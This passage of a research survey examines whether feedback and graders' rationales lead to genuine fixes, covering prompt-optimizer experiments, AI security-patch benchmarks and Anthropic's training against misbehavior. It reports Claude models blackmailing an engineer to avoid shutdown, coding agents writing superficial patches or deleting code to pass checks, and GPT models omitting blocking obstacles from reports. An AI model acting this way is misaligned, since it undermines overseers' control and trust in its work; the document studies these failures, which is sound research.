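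People may also accept a fix for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues had 125 students and professionals choose between pairs of AI-written patches. Participants valued correctness, and they also valued patches that made it clear how they removed the vulnerability. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the patches. Some then switched to that patch, although the code hadn't changed.

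Johnson's four ratings could still be adapted to AI failures if researchers defined the right type of fix before seeing any proposals. If the refund agent's only fault were that its tool failed without reporting an error, making the tool return an explicit error would count as correct, only telling the agent to verify refunds as partial, and softening its tone as incorrect. The researchers should also record whether each proposal repeats the grader's recommendation, to distinguish developers who chose a good fix themselves from those who copied one.

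## Automated prompt optimizers given correct, false and missing feedback

Researchers can replace the developer with a prompt optimizer, give it true reasons, false reasons or none, and repeat the whole repair dozens of times. This allows something close to the missing experiment. But the feedback usually comes from an answer key, a compiler or a program that checks the output, and is rarely an AI grader's rationale.

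### One round of a prompt optimizer

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimizer of that name (short for Genetic-Pareto). In a typical round:

1. GEPA picks one of the prompts it has kept so far and runs the AI system with it on a few training examples.
2. A feedback function returns a score for each example, along with text such as an error message or a list of the requirements that the output failed.
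3. A language model reads the prompt, the record of the run, the scores and the text, and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the system again on the same examples and discards the new prompt if the average score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the new prompt on a separate validation set and keeps it for later rounds.

GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score when its budget runs out. Until then, it also revises prompts that do best on only some of the examples, because they may contain something that the prompt with the best average lacks.

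The written feedback affects only what the language model writes in step 3. The scores determine which prompts are kept, so a misleading explanation may do little harm if the scores are accurate. The validation set also guards against one kind of superficial patch. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that a prompt that does better on the few examples used to write it may do no better on the full validation set.

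### The case for written feedback

GEPA raised the average score of the small model Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9% on six benchmarks, including contest mathematics and questions that require several documents. GRPO, which adjusts a model's weights using only numerical rewards, reached 48.9% with 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 7,000 at most. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0% to 65.2%, compared with 58.7% for the optimizer MIPROv2.

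Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model can learn more from language than from a number. But GEPA and GRPO differ in more than their feedback, since GEPA rewrites instructions and GRPO changes weights. GEPA's gains also depend on how it chooses which prompt to revise. On four of the benchmarks, it gained 12.4 points with its usual method but only 6.1 when it always revised the best prompt so far. None of the main experiments removes the text while keeping the scores.

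A follow-up with some of the same researchers does make that comparison. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other kinds of text, including code, and reports that adding "side information" to the score made the search four to six times faster and improved the final results. However, side information can be almost anything, including error messages, images and separate scores for each part of a task, so the result doesn't show that written reasons in particular helped.

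Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) also argue for written feedback in *Feedback Descent*. Their optimizer compares each new version with the best one so far and keeps the written reasons for every preference. It did about as well as GEPA at improving prompts, and it designed drug-like molecules that scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of more than 260,000 compounds. It also beat methods that learn from numerical rewards, but those methods differ from it in other ways, so the advantage may not come from the written feedback alone.

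### Critiques of answers that had failed

The strongest evidence that content matters comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already trained on reasoning problems with numerical rewards. It still failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training questions. The researchers showed it its failed answers with one of three kinds of feedback and asked it to try again:

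| Feedback | Questions repaired | Valid revisions |
|---|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, with the correct final answer | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| A step-by-step critique written by a model | 55.4% | 36.5% |

A verdict alone helped little on these questions, while a critique corrected the answers to more than half of them. Supplying the correct answer didn't help at all, which is odd because the model could have copied it, but it suggests that the critiques did more than reveal the answer.

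The critiques may have contained much of the correct working, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of explaining the error from the effect of recommending a fix. It also has no condition with false or irrelevant critiques of the same length. The researchers judged only 60% of the step-by-step critiques valid, but don't report the model's performance separately for valid and invalid ones.

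The model was also retrying the question that the critique discussed, whereas a developer wants a change that works on future cases. The researchers partly tested whether critiques help on new questions with Critique-GRPO, which trains models on a mix of first attempts and revised answers. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored about 4.5% higher on average across eight sets of reasoning problems than it did with ordinary GRPO. This improvement is useful but far smaller than the improvement on the questions that received critiques.

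### Feedback built on false answers

Some optimizers treat written feedback as a "textual gradient". An ordinary gradient gives the direction in which to adjust a model's parameters to reduce its errors. If written feedback worked the same way, feedback based on false answers should make a prompt worse.

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three tasks: graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. In each run, the optimizer rewrote the prompt ten times, using three training questions at a time. The feedback listed the question, the model's answer and the correct answer.

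In one condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a false one, such as the next multiple-choice option or a number shifted at random. In another, they left the answer out. In the simple version of the experiment, each new prompt immediately replaced the old one. No test discarded bad prompts, so nothing prevented false feedback from making the prompts worse.

The researchers also compared two ways of using the feedback. In the three-step method, the optimizer works out how the answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and finally writes a new prompt. In the one-step method, it writes the new prompt directly. The table gives the p-values for a loss of accuracy compared with correct feedback in the simple runs. After correction for multiple tests, only values below 0.0125 are significant.

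| Feedback and method | Science | Logic puzzles | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, three steps | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| False answers, one step | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| No answers, three steps | 0.95 | below 0.001 | 0.06 |
| No answers, one step | 0.87 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

False answers caused no significant loss on any task. Missing answers caused a clear loss on the logic puzzles and no significant loss elsewhere. In a longer test, the optimizer revised its prompt 100 times using consistently false answers, but the model didn't learn to give those answers.

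Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that optimizers mainly discover general instructions, such as to reason step by step, use the right format or keep the answer short enough to finish, and rarely learn a lesson from a particular question. Consistent with this, asking the model to improve its prompt, with no examples or feedback, raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic tasks. But arithmetic accuracy was higher still with feedback from correct answers, so that feedback did help.

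*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of an improvement in format. A model correctly answered 91 to a math problem but also mentioned 10 in its final sentence. The scoring program took the last number as the answer and marked it wrong. The optimizer added an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end of the response, and the model's next answer passed.

### A false critique that raised the score

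One of Melcer's best prompts for the logic puzzles came from a false critique. In this version of the experiment, a language model critic judged the answers without seeing the answer key, much as an AI grader does.

The puzzles ask whether each of three people is telling the truth, and sometimes the correct answer is "unknown". In one round, the model answered "unknown" for all three people. The critic replied that all three were telling the truth, although one person's status couldn't be determined. The optimizer concluded that these puzzles always have definite answers and wrote a prompt telling the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely.

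The new instruction was wrong about the puzzles, but it raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely the correct answer and the model was usually wrong when it gave that answer. Optimizers with access to the real answers had to allow for "unknown", so they usually wrote milder advice to try several approaches first. The model often didn't follow that advice and gave up early.

This superficial patch improves the average score because the prompt discourages an answer that is usually wrong, but the model will probably do worse on puzzles where that answer is right. Reporting accuracy separately for puzzles with and without definite answers would reveal the problem. The case also shows that the content of a critique can greatly affect the prompt, even when the critique is false.

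### How strong the evidence from false answers is

Melcer and colleagues ran each simple configuration 30 times. They estimate that each test had a 79% chance of detecting a large loss, which they define as 0.8 standard deviations of the results across runs. By the same calculation, the chance of detecting a loss of half a standard deviation was only a little over one in three, so the tests could easily have missed smaller but still useful differences.

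With the three-step method, results were slightly worse with false answers on all three tasks, but the combined p-value of about 0.12 is only weak evidence of a loss. The one-step results lean slightly the other way. The simple runs therefore make a large loss unlikely but don't show that true and false feedback are equally good.

The validated runs provide very little evidence. In these runs, the optimizer wrote three new prompts each time, tested them on 50 questions and kept the best only if it improved on the old prompt. This is closer to how people use optimizers, but with only five runs per configuration, each statistical test had just a 12% chance of detecting even a large loss. In an exploratory comparison, however, false answers in the validation set lowered accuracy on arithmetic (p = 0.024), which would make sense because those answers determine which prompts are kept.

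The false answers were also mostly random. One might have made a result look too high and the next too low, so they didn't teach the optimizer a consistent wrong lesson. A grader that blames every failure on an agent's tone would. The optimizer could also see the questions and may have recognized that some of the answers were false. The false feedback still contained true information, including what an answer should look like. This may explain why missing answers did more harm on the logic puzzles, since even a false "yes" or "no" shows that "unknown" isn't always the expected answer.

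Finally, the main experiments used one model, which is old by late 2026 standards. Newer models might be better at following true feedback or at spotting false feedback.

### Newer tests with the written feedback removed

*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) used GEPA to write instructions for removing personal details from text while keeping it useful. It compared a version that received only simple numerical feedback with one that received detailed feedback, a comparison missing from GEPA's main experiments. The numerical version did at least as well.

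In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the program around a text classifier. The agent could always see earlier programs and their scores. In one condition it also saw summaries written by a language model, and in another it saw the full records of what had happened. *MoMHa* (2026) reports a similar test.

| Experiment | Scores only | Scores and written feedback | Full records |
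|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, first dataset | about 0.62 | about 0.62 | not tested |
| *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, second dataset | about 0.69 | about 0.56 | not tested |
| *Meta-Harness*, median accuracy | 34.6% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| *MoMHa*, best accuracy | 41.0% | 34.9% | 57.0% |

Written summaries did not improve scores in these tests and sometimes lowered them, while full records helped a lot. Both papers suggest that summaries lose the details needed to trace a failure to its cause. This gives developers a reason to read the transcript rather than rely on the grader's account of it. But neither experiment compared full records alone with full records plus a summary, which would be closer to choosing whether to show developers the rationale as well as the transcript. The figures in *MoMHa* are also so close to those in *Meta-Harness* that they may not be independent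 evidence.

Detailed feedback may be more useful later in the search. On the second anonymization dataset, an optimizer that switched from simple numerical feedback to detailed feedback reached about 0.74, higher than with either kind alone. This would fit Melcer's explanation if the early gains came from general instructions that almost any feedback could lead to, and the later ones needed more specific information.

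### Which failures the optimizer sees

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, hid the examples from the model that rewrote the prompts. They used a search based on GEPA, with Qwen3.5-9B both doing the tasks and rewriting the prompts. When the rewriting model saw only the current prompt and a description of the task, average accuracy on new questions across five benchmarks rose by 1.4 points. It rose by 4.5 points when the optimizer also tested these blind rewrites on a few examples before considering them further. An optimizer that read a random mix of successes and failures gained 3.6 points.

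Optimizers that read only failures had the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but most of that came from one mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four benchmarks, the gain averaged 1.5 points for reading failures and 2.5 for tested blind rewrites. Zhou and Cheng ran each search once per benchmark, so differences of a few points could be chance. Their experiment also removed the examples along with any feedback on them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons.

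Feedback on a correct answer can make a prompt worse. In *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single revision based on feedback about a failed case raised a prompt's accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, while one based on feedback about a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. In a further test, feedback on failures again led to higher accuracy than feedback on correct answers on all three benchmarks. A model asked to criticize a good answer may invent a fault, as the code reviewers in Jin and Chen's experiment sometimes did. The *STEVE* result is hard to reconcile with Melcer's, since false answers also make correct work look wrong. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so either finding may not apply to other systems.

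Xu and colleagues also found that repeatedly fixing hard cases made the prompt worse. After 12 rounds it had grown to more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. Their remedy is to score each proposed prompt on some hard cases and on 20 cases drawn from those that the original prompt handled correctly:

value of a change = improvement on hard cases − λ × loss on the other cases

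λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 each round, so the optimizer becomes less willing to break what already works. It keeps a new prompt only if the value is above zero. In their example, this produced a prompt of about 300 tokens with 95.1% accuracy. A developer could use the same check on a mitigation, whether or not the rationale behind it was true.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, told an optimizer which answers each revision had fixed and which it had broken. In an exploratory test, this feedback reduced the number of answers that changed but didn't improve accuracy on new questions. Across their five benchmarks, prompts gained 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on new ones, so about a third of the gain didn't carry over.

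### Tasks where the content should matter

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Critiques helped a model correct particular answers that it had repeatedly failed to fix, while false answers did little measurable harm to prompts that seem to have improved mostly through general instructions. A developer's mitigation could resemble either case, depending on what caused the failure.

Specific feedback should matter more when an error could be in many places. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has L sequential steps and S options at each step. If the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, a solver guessing blindly may need about S^L attempts. If a critique identifies the first wrong step each time, the solver needs at most about S × L. If the critique also gives the correct step, it needs about L. With six steps and ten options each, that is 1,000,000,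 60 and 6 attempts. The calculation assumes that the critique is correct. Real models don't guess blindly, so the actual difference will be smaller.

Knowing where a failure occurred may not be enough to avoid repeating it. *BenchTrace* (2026) tested whether AI agents avoided repeating a failure after reflecting on it. Agents did significantly better when they had detected the failure, found the right step and diagnosed it correctly. Finding the step without the right diagnosis was associated with worse results. These are correlations, and easier failures may be both easier to diagnose and easier to avoid. Still, they suggest that citing a message may do harm when the reason attached to it is wrong.

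The content of feedback should also matter when the optimizer needs a fact it couldn't guess. GEPA wrote code for a type of AMD chip using feedback that included compiler errors and relevant sections of the technical manuals. Average use of the chip's vector hardware was 30.5%, compared with 4.3% for GPT-4o's ordinary attempts. General advice to think carefully wouldn't have supplied the chip's rules, and *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that adding general instructions was associated with smaller gains on math-like tasks. However, the chip experiment had no version with false or missing feedback, so it is only suggestive evidence that content matters.

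The refund agent could provide a sharper test. Suppose an empty reply means failure from the refund tool but success from the cancellation tool, and the agent's instructions don't explain this. An optimizer with no feedback could still add an instruction to check the work, but the agent would have no way to interpret an empty reply. True feedback would supply the rule, and feedback that consistently reversed it should make the agent perform worse. If both kinds of feedback still led to equally good prompts, that would be much stronger evidence that optimizers don't use the reasons they receive.

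## Fixes that pass the test and leave the fault in place

The optimizer that learned to avoid "unknown" had made a superficial patch. Melcer and colleagues could recognize it because they knew how the puzzles worked, but developers seldom know the correct answers in advance. In software security, researchers can also detect superficial patches by attacking the repaired program again with inputs that the original bug report didn't include.

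### A crash in one component and a fault in another

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent's repair to mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. A compiler turns a program into simpler instructions, and a virtual machine runs them. The compiler passes a call's arguments separately if there are 14 or fewer, but must pack them into a list if there are more.

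One kind of assignment passes two extra values along with the ordinary arguments, so the compiler should start packing everything into a list at 13 ordinary arguments. A line in the compiler set the threshold at 14 instead. With exactly 13, the compiler passed the values separately, but the total was 15, which the virtual machine handled as a packed list. It used one of the separate values as the list's address and read memory that it shouldn't have.

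The crash happened in the virtual machine, and nothing in the crash report pointed to the compiler. The project's developers corrected the packing condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, to make sure the value was a list before the virtual machine used it.

The new check stopped the reported crash but left the fault in place. Other parts of the virtual machine read arguments without the check, so a similar assignment to an array still read the wrong memory. If the first argument was a real list, the check passed, and the virtual machine unpacked that list as if it held all the arguments. The program then produced wrong results without crashing, which is harder to notice.

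### How many patches survive harder tests

An older benchmark, SEC-bench, has 300 repair tasks and accepts any patch that stops the crash caused by one known input. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of them. To test agents under stricter checks, Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, which has 213 tasks from 32 projects. In every task, the correct fix lies outside the functions in the crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed.

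They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' published fixes, so the agents may have remembered some of those fixes.

A PatchBench patch must pass two sets of checks. For security, it must stop the original crash and any variants that automated tools found by altering the input. For behavior, the patched program must give the same output on harmless inputs as a version with a reference fix that the researchers checked by hand. The patch must also cause no new memory errors and pass the project's own tests.

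| Agent | Stopped the reported crash | Passed all security checks | Passed all behavior checks | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the reported crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. The simple test also ranked some agents wrongly. OpenHands stopped far more reported crashes with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but produced slightly fewer good repairs. Raising Codex's limit from $5 to $25 per task increased its final score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

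Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the reported crash and failed another check. In 41 of them, it added a narrow check near the crash, as in the mruby example. Other agents sometimes removed the feature that crashed. One deleted the entire block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

Comparing outputs caught 18 Codex patches that had passed every other check. The researchers read these patches and found that none had fixed the flaw. Reviewing patches by hand, they also found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check, including the comparison, still left part of the root cause in place.

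### What the 81% figure covers

Shen and colleagues also report that 81% of Codex's patches changed a function in the crash trace. This figure comes from the 300 SEC-bench tasks, not from PatchBench. In 208 of those tasks, the developers' own fix also changed a function in the trace, so a good agent would often patch there.

On the other 92 tasks, where the developers' fix was somewhere else, Codex changed a function on the trace 64% of the time. If Codex submitted a patch for every task, it must have changed a function on the trace in about 88% of the 208 tasks where the fix belonged there. So Codex was less likely to patch near the crash when the fault was elsewhere, but it usually still did. Some of those patches could also have fixed the real fault, so 64% isn't exactly the rate of superficial patches.

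### What expert reviewers found

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The final had 63 flaws, most of them written by experts for the event. To see which ones a basic agent could repair, the reviewers ran Claude Code and a simple repair agent called MultiRetrieval in their own lab. For each flaw, both agents received the crash report and an input that triggered it.

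Automatic checks determined whether each patched program compiled, no longer crashed on the input that had crashed it, and passed its tests. Two experts then examined the patches that had passed. They found faults in 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of the 57 from MultiRetrieval.

The top two teams' patches in the competition were correct about 84% and 79% of the time, but the lab figures don't include competition entries. The lab figures probably count flaws rather than individual patches, because the remaining 33 and 31 match the number of flaws each agent fixed over three runs, according to the review. If so, the share of individual patches with faults could be higher. The agents used 2025 models, but the PatchBench results suggest that newer ones still have the problem.

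Several faults were hard to detect without knowing what the program was for. A common patch for endless loops limited the number of repetitions without correcting the cause of the loop. A patch to an image library produced wrong colors at the edges, because each pixel's color depended on its neighbors. Another patch caused a memory leak by removing a line that released memory.

The way a team chooses among patches can make this worse. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that repaired the most flaws in the final. It ran several agents and accepted the first patch that passed its checks. During development, the team noticed that some agents quickly produced bad patches that removed a function or made it return early. On projects with few tests, the system would often have accepted these first, so the team gave priority to agents that were more likely to be right.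 Developers who keep the first change that passes a grader's check also favor quick patches over careful ones.

### Attacking the program after the repair

*P2PATCH* makes the search for superficial patches part of the repair. One AI agent writes a working attack, and another changes the program until the attack fails. The first agent then attacks the repaired program, and the second must block any new attack that works. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 101 known vulnerabilities.

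In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker found another way in after the patch had blocked the first attack. The researchers didn't verify that every new attack used a different route, so some may have been minor variations of the first.

Passing the attacks used during repair doesn't show how a patch would handle others, so the researchers scored the final patches on attacks that people had written and neither agent had seen. They compared the full process with a single repair attempt based only on a description of the flaw:

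| Unseen attacks | Single attempt blocked | Full process blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the project's official fix | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Not blocked by the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |

The full process cost $2.09 per vulnerability on average, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt.

The second row is included because official fixes can also be incomplete. The library plexus-utils unpacks archives and should write files only inside a chosen folder, but a malicious archive could make it write elsewhere. In 2016, the developers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path. But if the folder is called "target", the path of a neighboring folder called "target_EVIL" begins with the same characters, so the check allowed files there. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by including the separator after the folder's name in the comparison.

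The 2016 fix was incomplete even though the developers had identified the right weakness and the right place to fix it. Experimenters therefore can't treat an official fix as a complete answer key.

### Whether a report draws the fix to the place it names

A crash report could lead an agent to patch the wrong place, but the agent might patch there anyway. All the agents in PatchBench received the report, and the main experiments didn't test agents without it. The agents could also run the program to see where it crashed. Adding a check there is usually the easiest way to stop the crash, so they had a reason to choose that place regardless of the report.

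Some cases from the Cyber Challenge are better evidence that the text matters. The project mongoose combines several source files into one large file, but its crash reports named the separate files. In the reviewers' lab tests, the agents patched the named files and missed the combined one. Some of the competition systems repaired flaws in mongoose correctly, so a good fix was still possible despite a misleading report.

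Reports can also help by locating the fault. Many of the competition systems failed to fix endless loops in a PDF library, where the reports gave little indication of the cause. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the systems' heavy reliance on crash traces, although the loops may also have been harder to repair than other flaws.

P2PATCH comes closest to a controlled comparison. One version of the system repaired the program from a description of the flaw. A second version also had a working attack that its fix had to block, but it didn't look for further attacks. Against unseen attacks that the official fix blocks, the second version did better on 10 vulnerabilities, worse on 3 and the same on 88. The average gain was 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

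In two of the three worse cases, the agent given the attack produced no accepted patch. In the third, Iranmanesh and colleagues found that the attack had narrowed the repair. The attack used one route for writing files outside the intended folder, and the agent closed only that route, while the agent given only the description closed more. So a specific example can narrow a fix, but it rarely did here. The comparison changed the agent's goal as well as its information, because the agent given the attack had to block it before finishing.

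The message a grader cites might also affect where developers make their fixes. In the refund example, the empty tool reply appears in an earlier message than the false promise to the customer. Researchers could give all developers the same failed transcript and acceptance test, but vary whether the grader cites the promise, the empty reply or no message. If the citation changed where developers made their fixes, the ease of passing the test couldn't fully explain their choices.

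### Training Claude on cases like the test

A change to a model's training is harder to check than a code patch, because there is no reference version of the model with the right behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) relied on separate audits instead. They studied a serious failure in earlier Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

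The most direct mitigation was to train the model on situations similar to those in the tests. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and used an AI grader to keep only the responses in which the AI refused. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these. In test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, its average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

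Next, they gave the model an extra instruction when it wrote its responses, such as to be honest and follow established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The model still refused, but it discussed its values and ethics more often. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

The researchers also tried a very different dataset, in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice. Claude drafted each answer, compared the draft with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), and then rewrote the draft.

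| Training data | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice with the final rewrite (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

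The advice and the largest set of refusals look equally good on the test alone. But training on scenarios like the test did not improve results on Anthropic's separate automated alignment assessment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the test. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios.

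Anthropic concludes that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior can work better than only showing it the behavior. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this for the test itself, because the scenarios were of the same kind. It is less clear that the reasons produced the wider improvement, because the largest set of refusals included reasons too, and the advice dataset also changed the situation and who faced the dilemma. Advice without the careful rewrite barely improved the test score, so the change of situation wasn't enough by itself either, and the best result may have needed both.

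Training a model directly on the test also makes the test less useful as a warning, because the model's score improves even though it may still misbehave elsewhere.

The researchers ran experiments to find the cause. They came to believe that safety training had mostly failed to cover situations in which a model acts on its own, after also considering whether training had accidentally rewarded the bad behavior. Nearly all of the safety training had used ordinary chats without tools. When they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training chats, performance on the test improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools. A grader could describe the model's stated motive from a blackmail transcript, but not what was missing from the training data.

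### When an instruction is enough

OpenAI used a much smaller mitigation for a milder problem. In November 2026, its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models sometimes failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In two tests, they did this more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions.

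Whether that is a root-cause fix depends partly on why the models left the obstacles out. If they had no guidance about what users wanted to know, the instruction supplies it. If training had rewarded them for appearing to finish the job, they would still have that habit, and the instruction would have to counteract it. Better results in Codex are compatible with both explanations. Developers could distinguish them by testing the model where the instruction has less influence, such as late in a long session or after a user asks for a very short summary.

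Whether the instruction is an adequate fix also depends on which system the developer is responsible for. It may be enough for Codex, where OpenAI can include it in every session. But the problem remains in the model itself, so a company that builds its own agent on that model can still run into it if it doesn't add a similar instruction.

The seriousness of the remaining failures also matters. Suppose an instruction reduces unreported obstacles from 20 in 100 blocked tasks to 5. Five unreported obstacles may be acceptable when the agent couldn't find an optional image, but not when it couldn't run a safety test before releasing software. Developers should also check tasks with no real obstacle, because users will learn to ignore the reports if the agent reports every trivial difficulty.

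### Measuring the quality of a developer's fix

None of these sources shows that a grader's rationale caused anyone to choose a mitigation. In the software studies, AI agents repaired code using crash reports, descriptions of flaws or working attacks. Anthropic's developers did change a model's training, but the reasons they tested were in the training data, where they taught the model how to behave, and did not come to the developers from a grader.

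These studies suggest ways for the missing experiment to go beyond testing fixes on unseen cases. Researchers could also audit the fixes separately in different kinds of situations, preferably using a different grader or checking what actually happened. If the same grader scored both the unseen cases and the audit, a fix that only suits that grader's preferences could do well on both. Experts could then read the fixes without knowing which developers had received a rationale.

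For the refund agent, even three simple tests would separate several mitigations. Suppose silent tool failures are the only cause of its false promises. These are the results one would expect:

| Mitigation | Refund fails silently | Cancellation fails silently | Refund succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soften the agent's tone | Passes the grader, but misleads | Still misleads | Correct but vague |
| Never confirm a refund | Passes | Still misleads | Withholds good news |
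| Return errors from the refund tool | Passes | Still misleads | Correct |
| Return errors from every tool | Passes | Passes | Correct |

All four mitigations pass the reported case. The second test also shows that repairing the refund tool isn't enough if the developer is responsible for the whole agent. If the experiment covered only refunds, the same repair would count as a root-cause fix. Researchers therefore need to decide which failures count as related before they see anyone's fix, or they could change the result by changing the tests. (As with the housing refusals, they should also include failures with several independent causes.)

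Expert review would catch problems that the tests miss, but experts may disagree about what the agent ought to do. Security reviewers can often refer to a project's intended behavior. To have experts judge something like whether an agent was evasive, the researchers would need to write down the intended behavior first and report how often the experts agreed.
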